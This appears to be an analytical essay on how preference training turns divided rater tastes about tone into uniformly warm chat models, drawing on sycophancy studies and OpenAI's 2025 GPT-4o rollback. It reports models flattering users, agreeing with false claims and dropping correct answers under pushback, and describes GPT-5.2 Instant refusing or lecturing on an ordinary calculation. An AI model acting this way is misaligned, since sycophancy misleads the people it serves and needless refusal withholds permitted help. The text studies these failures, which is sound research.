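Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces each rater's liking for a reply with the share of replies that the rater likes less. A strict rater ranks Effusive last of three, so its share is 1/6, counting Effusive itself as half a reply. The share would still be 1/6 if that rater's liking were −70 instead of −7. Effusive's share is 1/2 for middling raters and 5/6 for tolerant ones. The average across all raters is 0.20 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.55 × 5/6, which is again 0.617.

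A reward model can also learn from scores instead of comparisons. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, training it to minimise the squared error of its predictions moves them towards each reply's average score. In the invented example, this would put Friendly first, provided the scale went low enough to record a strict rater's dislike of Effusive. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained their reward models on HelpSteer2 ratings this way. The average still hides disagreement, because a reply that everyone scores 3 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and half score 5.

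Each rater's liking for a reply can deviate from the average for that reply. The two rankings agree if these deviations have the same distribution for every reply and are independent from one reply to the next. (The deviations must also meet a technical requirement that arbitrarily small differences between them can occur in either direction.) Ordinary misjudgements can satisfy these conditions, for example if raters are randomly a little too generous to some replies and a little too harsh on others.

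A divisive tone violates this condition. In the invented example, all raters like Plain equally, so its deviations are zero. Deviations range from −4.8 to +1.2 for Friendly (standard deviation 2.4) and from −10.5 to +4.5 for Effusive (standard deviation 5.8). Differences in tone thresholds produce this pattern because raters agree about replies below everyone's threshold and diverge as warmth increases. The deviations are also not independent, because strict raters score both warm replies lower than the average rater does.

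The rankings can agree even when the condition does not hold. Suppose each point of excess warmth reduced liking by 1.5 points instead of 2. Strict raters' liking would then be 0 for Friendly and −4.5 for Effusive, and middling raters' liking for Effusive would be 3. Average liking would be 4.0 for Friendly and 4.25 for Effusive, so both methods would rank Effusive first.

Every rater would still rank the three replies in the same order, so the comparisons would be identical to those produced by the harsher penalty. A training method that used only comparisons would have to give the same ranking in both cases, and in one of them that ranking would not match average liking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons alone cannot always recover the ranking by average liking, however many a developer collects.

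Separate comparisons can also fail to reveal what types of rater exist, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Imagine a second pool with these rankings, from best to worst:

- 45% rank the replies Friendly, Effusive, Plain.
- 35% rank them Effusive, Friendly, Plain.
- 20% rank them Plain, Effusive, Friendly.

The pairwise votes are the same as in the original pool, at 55–45, 80–20 and 80–20. But in this pool, the people who prefer Plain would choose Effusive over Friendly, unlike the strict raters. A developer could tell the pools apart by asking each person to rank all three replies.

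### Whether strength of feeling should count

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of the harm caused by ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so most comparisons favor responses that leave it out. The assistant learns not to mention it, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives a minority of information they badly need. Too much warmth rarely does as much harm, but the same problem arises if most users slightly prefer a tone that a few find unbearable.

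However, counting how strongly raters feel can let the people with the most extreme reactions decide the result, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. If the strict raters rated their liking at −16 for Friendly and −30 for Effusive, the averages would be 0.8 and −1.1. Plain would win with an average of 1.0, even though 80% of raters put it last. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the strict raters were suffering or exaggerating.

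How strongly people report a preference can also depend on who recruits and trains them. One vendor's raters judged the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and their judgements cluster around "better" for one reply or the other. Another vendor's raters judged the multilingual part, and their judgements cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. If training caused it, a reward model that weighted judgements by strength would give the first vendor's raters more influence for reasons unrelated to taste.

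The Borda count limits how much one person can gain by exaggerating, but raters can still manipulate it. Middling raters like Friendly most and actually prefer Effusive to Plain. If they all claimed to prefer Plain, Effusive's share of the vote against Plain would drop from 80% to 55%, and its Borda count from 0.617 to 0.533. Friendly would then win with an unchanged 0.583. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to do this because they may never use the model, but users who know that their votes affect future replies have more reason to.

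### How real reward models score divided pairs

In the invented example, a reward model fitted to every label gives Effusive only a slight lead, a 54% chance of winning. Real reward models give one side a much larger lead when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one model on aggregated labels and another on all the individual labels, then tested both on about 500 new pairs.

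For each test pair, the researchers recorded the reward model's probability that the reply it scored higher would win, with 0.5 meaning an exact tie. They averaged these probabilities separately for each level of rater agreement. A high-agreement preference was one in which no rater rejected the majority's choice, and a high-agreement tie was one that most raters called a tie.

| Judgements in MultiPref | Trained on aggregated labels | Trained on all labels |
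|---|---|---|
| High-agreement preference | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| High-agreement tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 |

When trained on aggregated labels, the model favoured one reply as strongly in pairs that divided raters as in pairs they agreed on. Training on all labels weakened its preferences overall, but the difference between divided and agreed pairs was still negligible. Both versions had weaker preferences in ties, which shows that they could detect some pairs in which the replies were about equally good, but disagreement between raters had no similar effect.

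The HelpSteer2 results are less stark. The Bradley-Terry model trained on aggregated labels averaged 0.75 for high-agreement preferences and 0.67 for ties, while the one trained on all labels averaged 0.72 and 0.63. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict helpfulness scores directly. With aggregated labels, the average gap between its two predicted scores was 1.57 points for high-agreement preferences, 0.86 for ties and 1.22 for diverging preferences. The gap was therefore somewhat smaller when raters disagreed than when they agreed, but it rose to 1.34 when the disagreement was stronger, with raters significantly preferring opposite replies.

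Zhang and colleagues tested whether developers could use a small gap between two replies' scores to identify pairs that strongly divide people. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for random guessing. The Bradley-Terry model did no better than random guessing. It scored 0.458 on MultiPref with aggregated labels and 0.438 with all labels, and 0.482 and 0.489 respectively on HelpSteer2. Two much larger published reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Models that predict a range of scores for each reply did better.

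Keeping all the labels also made the Bradley-Terry models slightly worse at predicting individual raters' choices. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. Developers who test only for accuracy therefore have little reason to keep the extra labels.

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a 55–45 split with two nearly equal scores, so it does not require this overconfidence. The overconfidence may arise because divided pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as length or format. A reward model that has learned to favour one of those features will give the two replies very different scores, whether or not people agree about the feature. The same could happen with warmth, and later training would then push the chat model towards the warmer reply. Zhang and colleagues did not test pairs that differed only in tone, so the evidence for this is indirect.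 A direct test would use replies with the same content, like Friendly and Effusive, and compare the reward model's probability with the share of people who prefer each one.

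## How optimisation changes the model's tone

In the invented example, where 55% of raters prefer Effusive to Friendly, the reward model scores Effusive only 0.152 higher. Training the chat model to maximise those scores can still make its tone almost uniformly effusive.

### How a 55% majority becomes near uniformity

The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises any departure from the starting model, which is the chat model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

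average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for different replies have moved from the old model's, and is zero if the probabilities are the same. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a small β lets the model move further to increase reward.

Suppose training shifts a little probability from Friendly to Effusive. The average reward rises, but past a certain point the penalty rises faster. At the best balance, the two effects cancel out for every pair of replies, which happens when:

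new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If the starting model writes only Friendly and Effusive responses, in equal numbers, the odds of Effusive become exp(0.152/β) to 1. The last column of the table shows the result if the starting model instead writes Effusive only 10% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Effusive's share, from 50% | Effusive's share, from 10% |
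|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 82% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 21 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 4 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that when raters choose between two replies, the solution raises each reply's share of the vote to the power 1/β. If 80% of raters prefer one reply, β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both equally often, the trained model favours that reply by about a million to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in the vote. The same result holds for DPO. A 55% majority in a two-reply contest would give Effusive an 88% share at β = 0.1. The figure in the table is lower because the scores in the invented example also have to fit the votes against Plain.

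The formula has no term for who is asking, so at β = 0.1 strict and tolerant users both get Effusive 82% of the time. The pool's average liking for the model's replies falls from 3.65 to 3.55 while the average reward rises, because Effusive has a higher score than Friendly even though the pool likes it less on average.

Amplifying the majority is useful if the minority votes are mistakes, because it then cleans up noisy data as a majority vote would, as Slocum and colleagues point out. They note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement may be random. But a developer who chooses a small β to suppress careless clicks also suppresses the minority's actual preferences about tone.

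Earlier decisions about labels also affect the result. Training the reward model on the majority choices of three-person panels raises Effusive's share at β = 0.1 from 82% to 93%. Real reward models can have a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues found an average win probability of 0.798 for divided MultiPref pairs. This corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, which at β = 0.1 would give the lower-scoring reply about a one-in-a-million chance.

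With some methods, the size of the lead doesn't matter. If a developer has the chat model write four replies and sends the user the highest-scoring one, the user gets an Effusive reply whenever at least one of the four is Effusive. If the model writes Friendly and Effusive replies equally often, this happens 94% of the time, whether Effusive's lead is 0.152 or 10. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, also has the model write several replies to each prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two Friendly and two Effusive replies, this gives each Effusive reply +1 and each Friendly reply −1, however close their scores were.

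The starting model can also determine the outcome. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If the starting model almost never writes a certain reply, that reply can stay rare even when raters like it. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a reply that the starting model writes 1% of the time. With β = 1, training would reproduce the raters' split if the starting model wrote both replies equally often, but here the preferred reply's share rises only to about 4%. A model that learned a gushing style from its example replies could therefore keep it even if most raters prefer another style, and a developer who saw only the finished model might wrongly blame the raters.

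These calculations describe an ideal solution with two or three fixed replies. Real training stops before reaching that solution, and real replies vary in many ways besides warmth, so the percentages illustrate the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

### When a few high-scoring replies take over

Harder optimisation can also reverse the direction of a change in tone. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a behaviour more common. With a large β, the behaviour spreads if replies with it score higher on average than replies without it. With a small β, which means harder optimisation, the few highest-scoring replies matter much more, because the exponential function magnifies their scores.

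Suppose half of the starting model's replies open with reassurance. Nine in ten of these score 0 because the reassurance is clumsy, and the rest score 2. Every reply without reassurance scores 0.5. Reassuring replies have the lower average (0.2), so at β = 2 their share falls slightly, to 48%. At β = 0.5 it rises to 70%, and at β = 0.1 it is almost 100%. A developer who tested only the weakest optimisation, β = 2, would conclude that the reward model discourages reassurance.

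Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it. The effect also depends on the starting model varying its behaviour, because training cannot favour reassuring responses over others if the model always or never reassures. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement over correction, and the resulting gap in reward changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. They measured agreement with false claims, so applying their findings to reassurance is an inference from the mathematics.

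### Past the warmth that raters saw

Raters in the invented example never saw a reply warmer than Effusive, which has a warmth of 8, but the reward model has to score whatever the chat model writes during training. If the chat model wrote a Gushing reply with a warmth of 12, then by the rule for liking, strict raters would give it −15, middling raters −6 and tolerant raters 3. Every rater would like it less than either Friendly or Effusive.

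The reward model has no comparisons that would reveal this. Between Friendly and Effusive, its scores rose by about 0.05 for each point of warmth. If it extends that trend, it scores Gushing about 0.2 higher than Effusive and above every other reply. It has then turned the tolerant majority's preference for warmth up to 9 into a rule that warmer is always better.

The KL penalty offers some protection because Gushing is rare at the start. If the starting model writes one Gushing reply for every 100 Effusive ones, Gushing's share of the two is about 7% after training at β = 0.1. Its share is more than a third at β = 0.05 and over 99% at β = 0.02. The penalty delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Asking raters to compare replies from the partly trained model would fix the reward model's mistake, since they would choose Effusive over Gushing every time.

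Making a model warmer by supervised fine-tuning carries less of this risk, because the model imitates replies with a fixed level of warmth. In the warmth-training experiments described next, measured warmth rose quickly over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off.

### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

The most thorough test of warmth training is by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. The experiment shows the effects of training a model to be warm, but because it used no reward model, it doesn't show what happens when raters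 reward warmth.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. When users added a false belief, such as a wrong guess at the answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad but stated no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

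Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the data. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Length did not explain the warm models' additional errors either. Warm replies were shorter on average (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors to 6.99 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but Llama-8b kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

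Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set at nearly ten times the size and used the same conversations with ChatGPT's original replies as a control, which the earlier work lacked. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows their results, averaged across the models, for the three question sets that both studies used.

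| Percentage correct | Before fine-tuning | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the conversations themselves, which differ a lot from short factual tests.

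The two controls produced different results, for several possible reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm rewrites with cold rewrites, while Shi and colleagues compared warm rewrites with the original replies, so in the second comparison the quality of the writing may have differed along with the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues also included larger models and collected free-text answers, whereas Shi and colleagues relied mostly on multiple-choice questions and exact matches. Shi and colleagues' models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before training, which left little room to detect an increase.

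Another of their own experiments suggests that warmth does make models less honest. They produced two versions of a smaller training set of 4,803 examples. One had warm replies throughout, while the other, "adaptive" version varied the tone by subject: direct for mathematics, firm where the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. With adaptive tone, the same models scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 questions, so any one of these differences could be partly chance, but uniform warmth did worse than adaptive tone in all three models.

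Shi and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to preference training, using reinforcement learning to reward one model for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined, and it became slightly more sycophantic. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a single run. Together, the two papers give fair evidence that indiscriminate warmth makes models less likely to contradict users. The evidence that it reduces factual recall is weaker, since ordinary fine-tuning can do the same.

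### When a judge's rubric rewards agreement

Many developers now use LLM judges for some of the scoring during training. The judge follows a *rubric*, a written list of what to reward, so the rubric's wording can affect tone and agreement as much as human raters' tastes do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this at Meta, in the same work in which they found a modest leaning towards agreeable replies in human preference data.

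The researchers started with 3,602 values that others had identified in real conversations with AI, and searched for ones that would make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, the language model Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it by prioritising its opposite. The researchers then used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics. They tested every copy on 3,328 messages designed to invite agreement, and counted how often it agreed when it should have objected.

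After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the emphasised rubrics, 37.89% with a neutral rubric and 36.93% with the suppressed rubrics. The gap between the emphasised and suppressed rubrics was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training ended. This fits the expectation that more optimisation strengthens the rewarded behaviour.

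Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values because they were likely to produce the effect, so 2.95 points is not an estimate of a typical rubric's effect. When they tried 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

The wording of the rubrics may explain why the selected values had this effect. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the one for supportiveness, which had the largest gap at 5.98 points, rewarded replies that validate the user's views. Claude Opus had defined kindness partly as agreement, although the instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy. Suppressing empathy, the selected value closest to warmth, left inappropriate agreement above the neutral level, while suppressing each of the other 19 values brought it below that level.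 A developer could write a rubric that asks for a warm manner and also rewards correction, but this experiment did not test one.

### How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone in 2025 and 2026

An update to GPT-4o showed these problems in a deployed product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

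OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores Friendly 0.3 higher than Effusive, and the thumbs signal scores Effusive 0.5 higher than Friendly. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, Friendly leads by 0.14 and Effusive's share at β = 0.1 is 20%. If the two signals have equal weight, Effusive leads by 0.10 and its share is 73%. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

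Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour, and they conflicted:

- *Offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- *A/B tests*, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, suggested that those users liked it.
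- *Expert testers* spent time talking to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of its A/B test results and later called this the wrong decision. The tests could not independently check the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked at the time. In the invented example, a side-by-side test of Friendly and Effusive would repeat the 55–45 vote that trained the model. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

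Users then made the opposite complaint about GPT-5, released in August 2025. They found it too cold, and OpenAI later made it warmer. By March 2026, OpenAI was responding to complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant was overbearing, and GPT-5.3 Instant dropped openings like the one in the San Francisco answer.

Besides excess warmth, OpenAI's March post describes GPT-5.2 Instant as sometimes overly cautious or preachy. OpenAI says that the new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, cuts back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow. GPT-5.2 Instant begins with a long explanation of what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant starts on the calculation. OpenAI also reports that the new model hallucinates less, including 26.8% less on high-stakes questions when it can search the web. The update changed many other things, so this does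 not show that a less effusive model is more accurate.

### What the sequence can prove

If users have different tone thresholds, we would expect the default to swing between too warm and too cold. In the invented pool, 55% would prefer Effusive to a Friendly default, while the other 45% would object to an Effusive one. Each change therefore produces complaints from a different group, even though nobody's taste has changed.

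But the same sequence could occur if all users had the same threshold and OpenAI kept missing it, first on one side and then on the other. Opposite reactions to one model at the same time are better evidence that users disagree. Some people missed GPT-4o's intimacy while others complained about ChatGPT's "cringe" tone, and in April 2025 many users liked an update that troubled some expert testers. These reactions show that people disagree, but not how many are on each side.

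Neither of OpenAI's accounts shows that disagreement among raters caused a particular tone. OpenAI names user feedback as a likely contributor to the model's behaviour after the April 2025 update, which is direct evidence that a reward based on users' reactions helped change that behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't say whether those users disagreed with one another, and a unanimous liking for flattery would have had the same effect. OpenAI gives no cause for the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in its announcement of the new model.

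Safety training is a plausible alternative explanation for GPT-5.2 Instant's tone. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this would become a more important part of its safety work. A model trained to be careful with distressed users may treat an ordinary question as a sign of distress. Someone might say "take a breath" to a person in a panic, and the refusals and disclaimers that users disliked also suggest too much caution. If this explanation is right, "you're not broken" came from applying a precaution too widely and had little to do with raters who enjoy warmth. The explanation fits the examples well, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

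Written instructions may also change a model's tone. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines call for models that are empathetic and engaging, and that Anthropic has described wanting its model Claude to have a warm relationship with users. Developers can build such aims into example replies, judges' rubrics or the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to a chat model before each conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy before it could restore the old model. Developers can therefore change tone within hours, without any new judgements from raters.

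The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning may also affect tone. OpenAI says that both people and existing models write them, so a new model can inherit habits from an older one.

Testing a model after each stage of training would help to separate these causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of openly available models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes objecting after the model had answered. Claims in the prompt swayed every model before any fine-tuning or preference training. Abandoning an answer when the user merely objected was largely absent at that stage, but appeared in every later version, including those given only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training therefore cannot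 be the only source of either behaviour in these models.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on ChatGPT, because its intermediate versions are not public. To study tone in an equivalent way, researchers would ask a model the San Francisco question before fine-tuning and again after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and safety training. They would ask it with and without the system prompt at each stage, and record when the unrequested reassurance first appears. If it appeared only after preference training, they could retrain the model without the tolerant raters' judgements and see whether the reassurance went away.

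## Training methods that keep the disagreement

If preference training makes a model effusive, retraining it without the judgements of raters who tolerate that tone would only replace one group's taste with another's. Other methods keep the disagreement and let it influence training. Some require the developer to know only the raters' judgements, while others also require knowing who made each one, which group that person belongs to, or what tone that person says they like.

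### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed *distributional preference learning* for data that doesn't identify the raters. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the scores as normally distributed. When a rater prefers reply A to reply B, the training penalty is:

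−log Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the figure in brackets into the probability that A wins. If A has a mean of 2 and B a mean of 1, that probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 59% when both are 3. A wide spread therefore lets the model predict a nearly even split even when the replies have different means.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the predictions to measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. Their measure is the *explained variance*:

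r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a reply)

The r² is 1 if the replies account for all the variation in scores, and it falls as more of the variation depends on things that aren't in the model's input. In the invented example, the three replies' mean scores have a variance of 1.6, and the average variance within a reply is 13.2, so r² is about 0.11. A rater's score therefore depends much more on who the rater is than on which reply they read.

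On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness labels. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without telling the model which label was which. A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Since 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and harmlessness labels alone in the other, a developer can only compare values from the same version. A developer also can't tell the cause of a low r² from the value alone, because careless clicks widen the predicted spread just as differing tastes do. Telling them apart still requires repeated questions.

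The original method did poorly on real disagreements between raters. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, it predicted raters' choices correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They then trained a new version to predict how many raters would call a pair a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight, and anything larger as significant. This version also takes into account that a rater who likes one reply tends to like a similar one.

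They again used AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, to test how well each model identified pairs that strongly divide raters. On MultiPref, the new version scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model, and was just as good at predicting which reply raters preferred. On HelpSteer2, the best detector predicted the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5, and flagged replies likely to get both 1s and 5s. It scored 0.648 but was slightly less accurate than Bradley-Terry at predicting which reply raters preferred (65.9% against 68.3%).

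These gains are modest. At 0.615, the model puts a divisive pair and an ordinary one in the wrong order 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately. If a developer removed pairs like Friendly and Effusive, the chat model's tone would depend more on its example replies and on what the reward model learned from other pairs.

### Margins for divided pairs

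Padmakumar and colleagues keep a single score per reply but change how far apart training pushes the scores of two replies. They subtract a *margin* from the score difference in the Bradley-Terry penalty, so the preferred reply needs a larger lead before the penalty becomes small. The margin is 1 if all judgements agree, 0.6 if they split 80–20, 0.1 if they split 55–45, and 0 if they split evenly.

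When every label on a pair of replies is kept, the margin raises the best-fitting score gap from 1.39 to 1.81 for an 80–20 split, but only from 0.20 to 0.21 for a 55–45 split. The margin therefore makes the gap on a divided pair smaller relative to the gaps on pairs where raters agree. The gap shrinks in absolute terms only if the developer rescales all the scores afterwards.

Collecting several human judgements for every pair is expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, judge each training pair ten times. For 150 pairs, they then compared the reward model's predictions with their annotators' estimates of how a wider group would vote. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with more than one good answer and stayed at about 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer.

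Using a language model this way is risky for tone because its ten answers vary through partly random word choice, which has little to do with how people's tastes vary. If Llama chose the warmer reply every time, a pair that divides people would get the same margin as a unanimous one, and training would push its scores further apart. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may misrepresent groups of users, and say that several human judgements per pair would be better.

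### Choosing a reply when scores are spread out

A developer whose reward model predicts a spread of scores must still decide what to train the chat model to maximise. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest *risk aversion*, which lowers a reply's reward when its scores vary widely. They tested this on jailbreaks by ranking replies on their 0.01 quantile, the score that a reply is predicted to fall below only 1% of the time. A harmful reply that one group of raters found helpful and another rejected has a wide spread, so its 0.01 quantile is low.

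An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the mean-and-variance model and 32.1% for the version with fixed scores. Predicting a spread only helped once the researchers used it to penalise divisive replies. This risk aversion lowered the rate to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for the fixed-score version. Accuracy on harmless requests fell by two points in the mean-and-variance model and didn't change in the fixed-score version.

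The same rule can be applied to warmth. In the invented example, the standard deviation of liking is 5.8 for Effusive, 2.4 for Friendly and 0 for Plain.

| What the developer maximises | Plain | Friendly | Effusive | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean liking | 1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | Friendly |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1 | 1.4 | −2.3 | Friendly |
| Mean minus 1.5 standard deviations | 1 | 0.2 | −5.2 | Plain |
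| Liking in the worst-off group | 1 | −1 | −7 | Plain |

Effusive wins the Borda count but loses under all four rules. Friendly wins if the developer subtracts less than about 1.17 standard deviations, and Plain wins if the developer subtracts more. Plain also wins under the 0.01 quantile, which is far more cautious, because strict raters make up much more than 1% of the pool.

Strong risk aversion favours bland replies because nobody objects to them, even if nobody likes them much. How bland the result is depends on the alternatives. If the chat model could also write the Mild reply, which every rater gives a liking of 3, Mild would beat Plain under every rule in the table and would win under the last three. A cautious developer should therefore include moderately warm replies among the candidates. This recommendation is inferred from invented numbers, since the jailbreak experiment did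 not measure tone.

### Why comparisons are not enough

The figures in the table come from raters' liking scores. A developer who has only comparisons knows that Effusive beats Friendly by 55 to 45 and that each beats Plain by 80 to 20. The mean-and-variance model can reproduce those votes exactly in more than one way, as these two fits show:

| | Plain | Friendly | Effusive | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
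| First fit, mean | 0 | 0.84 | 1.04 | Effusive |
| First fit, standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 1.24 | – |
| First fit, mean minus one standard deviation | 0 | −0.16 | −0.20 | Plain |
| Second fit, mean | 0 | 1.19 | 1.40 | Effusive |
| Second fit, standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | – |
| Second fit, mean minus one standard deviation | −1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | Friendly |

Both fits match the votes equally well, yet the same risk-averse rule picks Plain under the first and Friendly under the second. Both also give Effusive the highest mean, although raters like Friendly more than Effusive on average. More replies would narrow the possible fits, but only if liking is normally distributed and independent from one reply to the next. It is neither in this example, because strict raters dislike both of the warmer replies.

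To apply these rules with any confidence, a developer has to ask raters how strongly they feel. The "slight" and "significant" labels in MultiPref and the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 provide some of this information. But such data has the same problems as other scores, because some raters are harsher than others and some exaggerate.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fit a reward model for each group, then train the chat model to make the lowest average reward among the groups as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) among earlier attempts to represent several groups, and note that this earlier work relied on simulated disagreements whose features and frequencies the researchers chose.

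In the invented example, strict raters are the worst-off group for both Friendly (−1) and Effusive (−7), while all three groups give Plain a 1. The rule therefore selects Plain, even though 80% of raters put it last. The rule's appeal is that no group gets a tone it dislikes. The main objection is that tolerant raters lose 7 points compared with Effusive so that strict raters can gain 2 compared with Friendly.

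The rule depends even more than risk aversion does on how strongly raters feel, because it compares liking across groups. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, and each group's separate model has its own arbitrary zero. If the developer measured each group's loss relative to its favourite reply, the largest loss would be 7 points for Plain, 3 for Friendly and 8 for Effusive, and Friendly would win. Each group's ranking of the replies is the same in both calculations.

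The developer also has to identify the strict raters and group them together, or the rule won't protect them. If strict raters make up 20% of the pool in every country, grouping raters by country gives every country the same averages, and the rule selects Friendly.

### Conditioning on the rater

When the data identifies the person behind each judgement, a developer can learn how that person uses the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 people in PRISM, who had scored replies from 0 to 100. The method predicts a rater's score as the shared reward model's score times a personal slope, plus a personal offset. Because few people gave enough scores for a reliable estimate, Raj moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is:

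τ² / (τ² + V)

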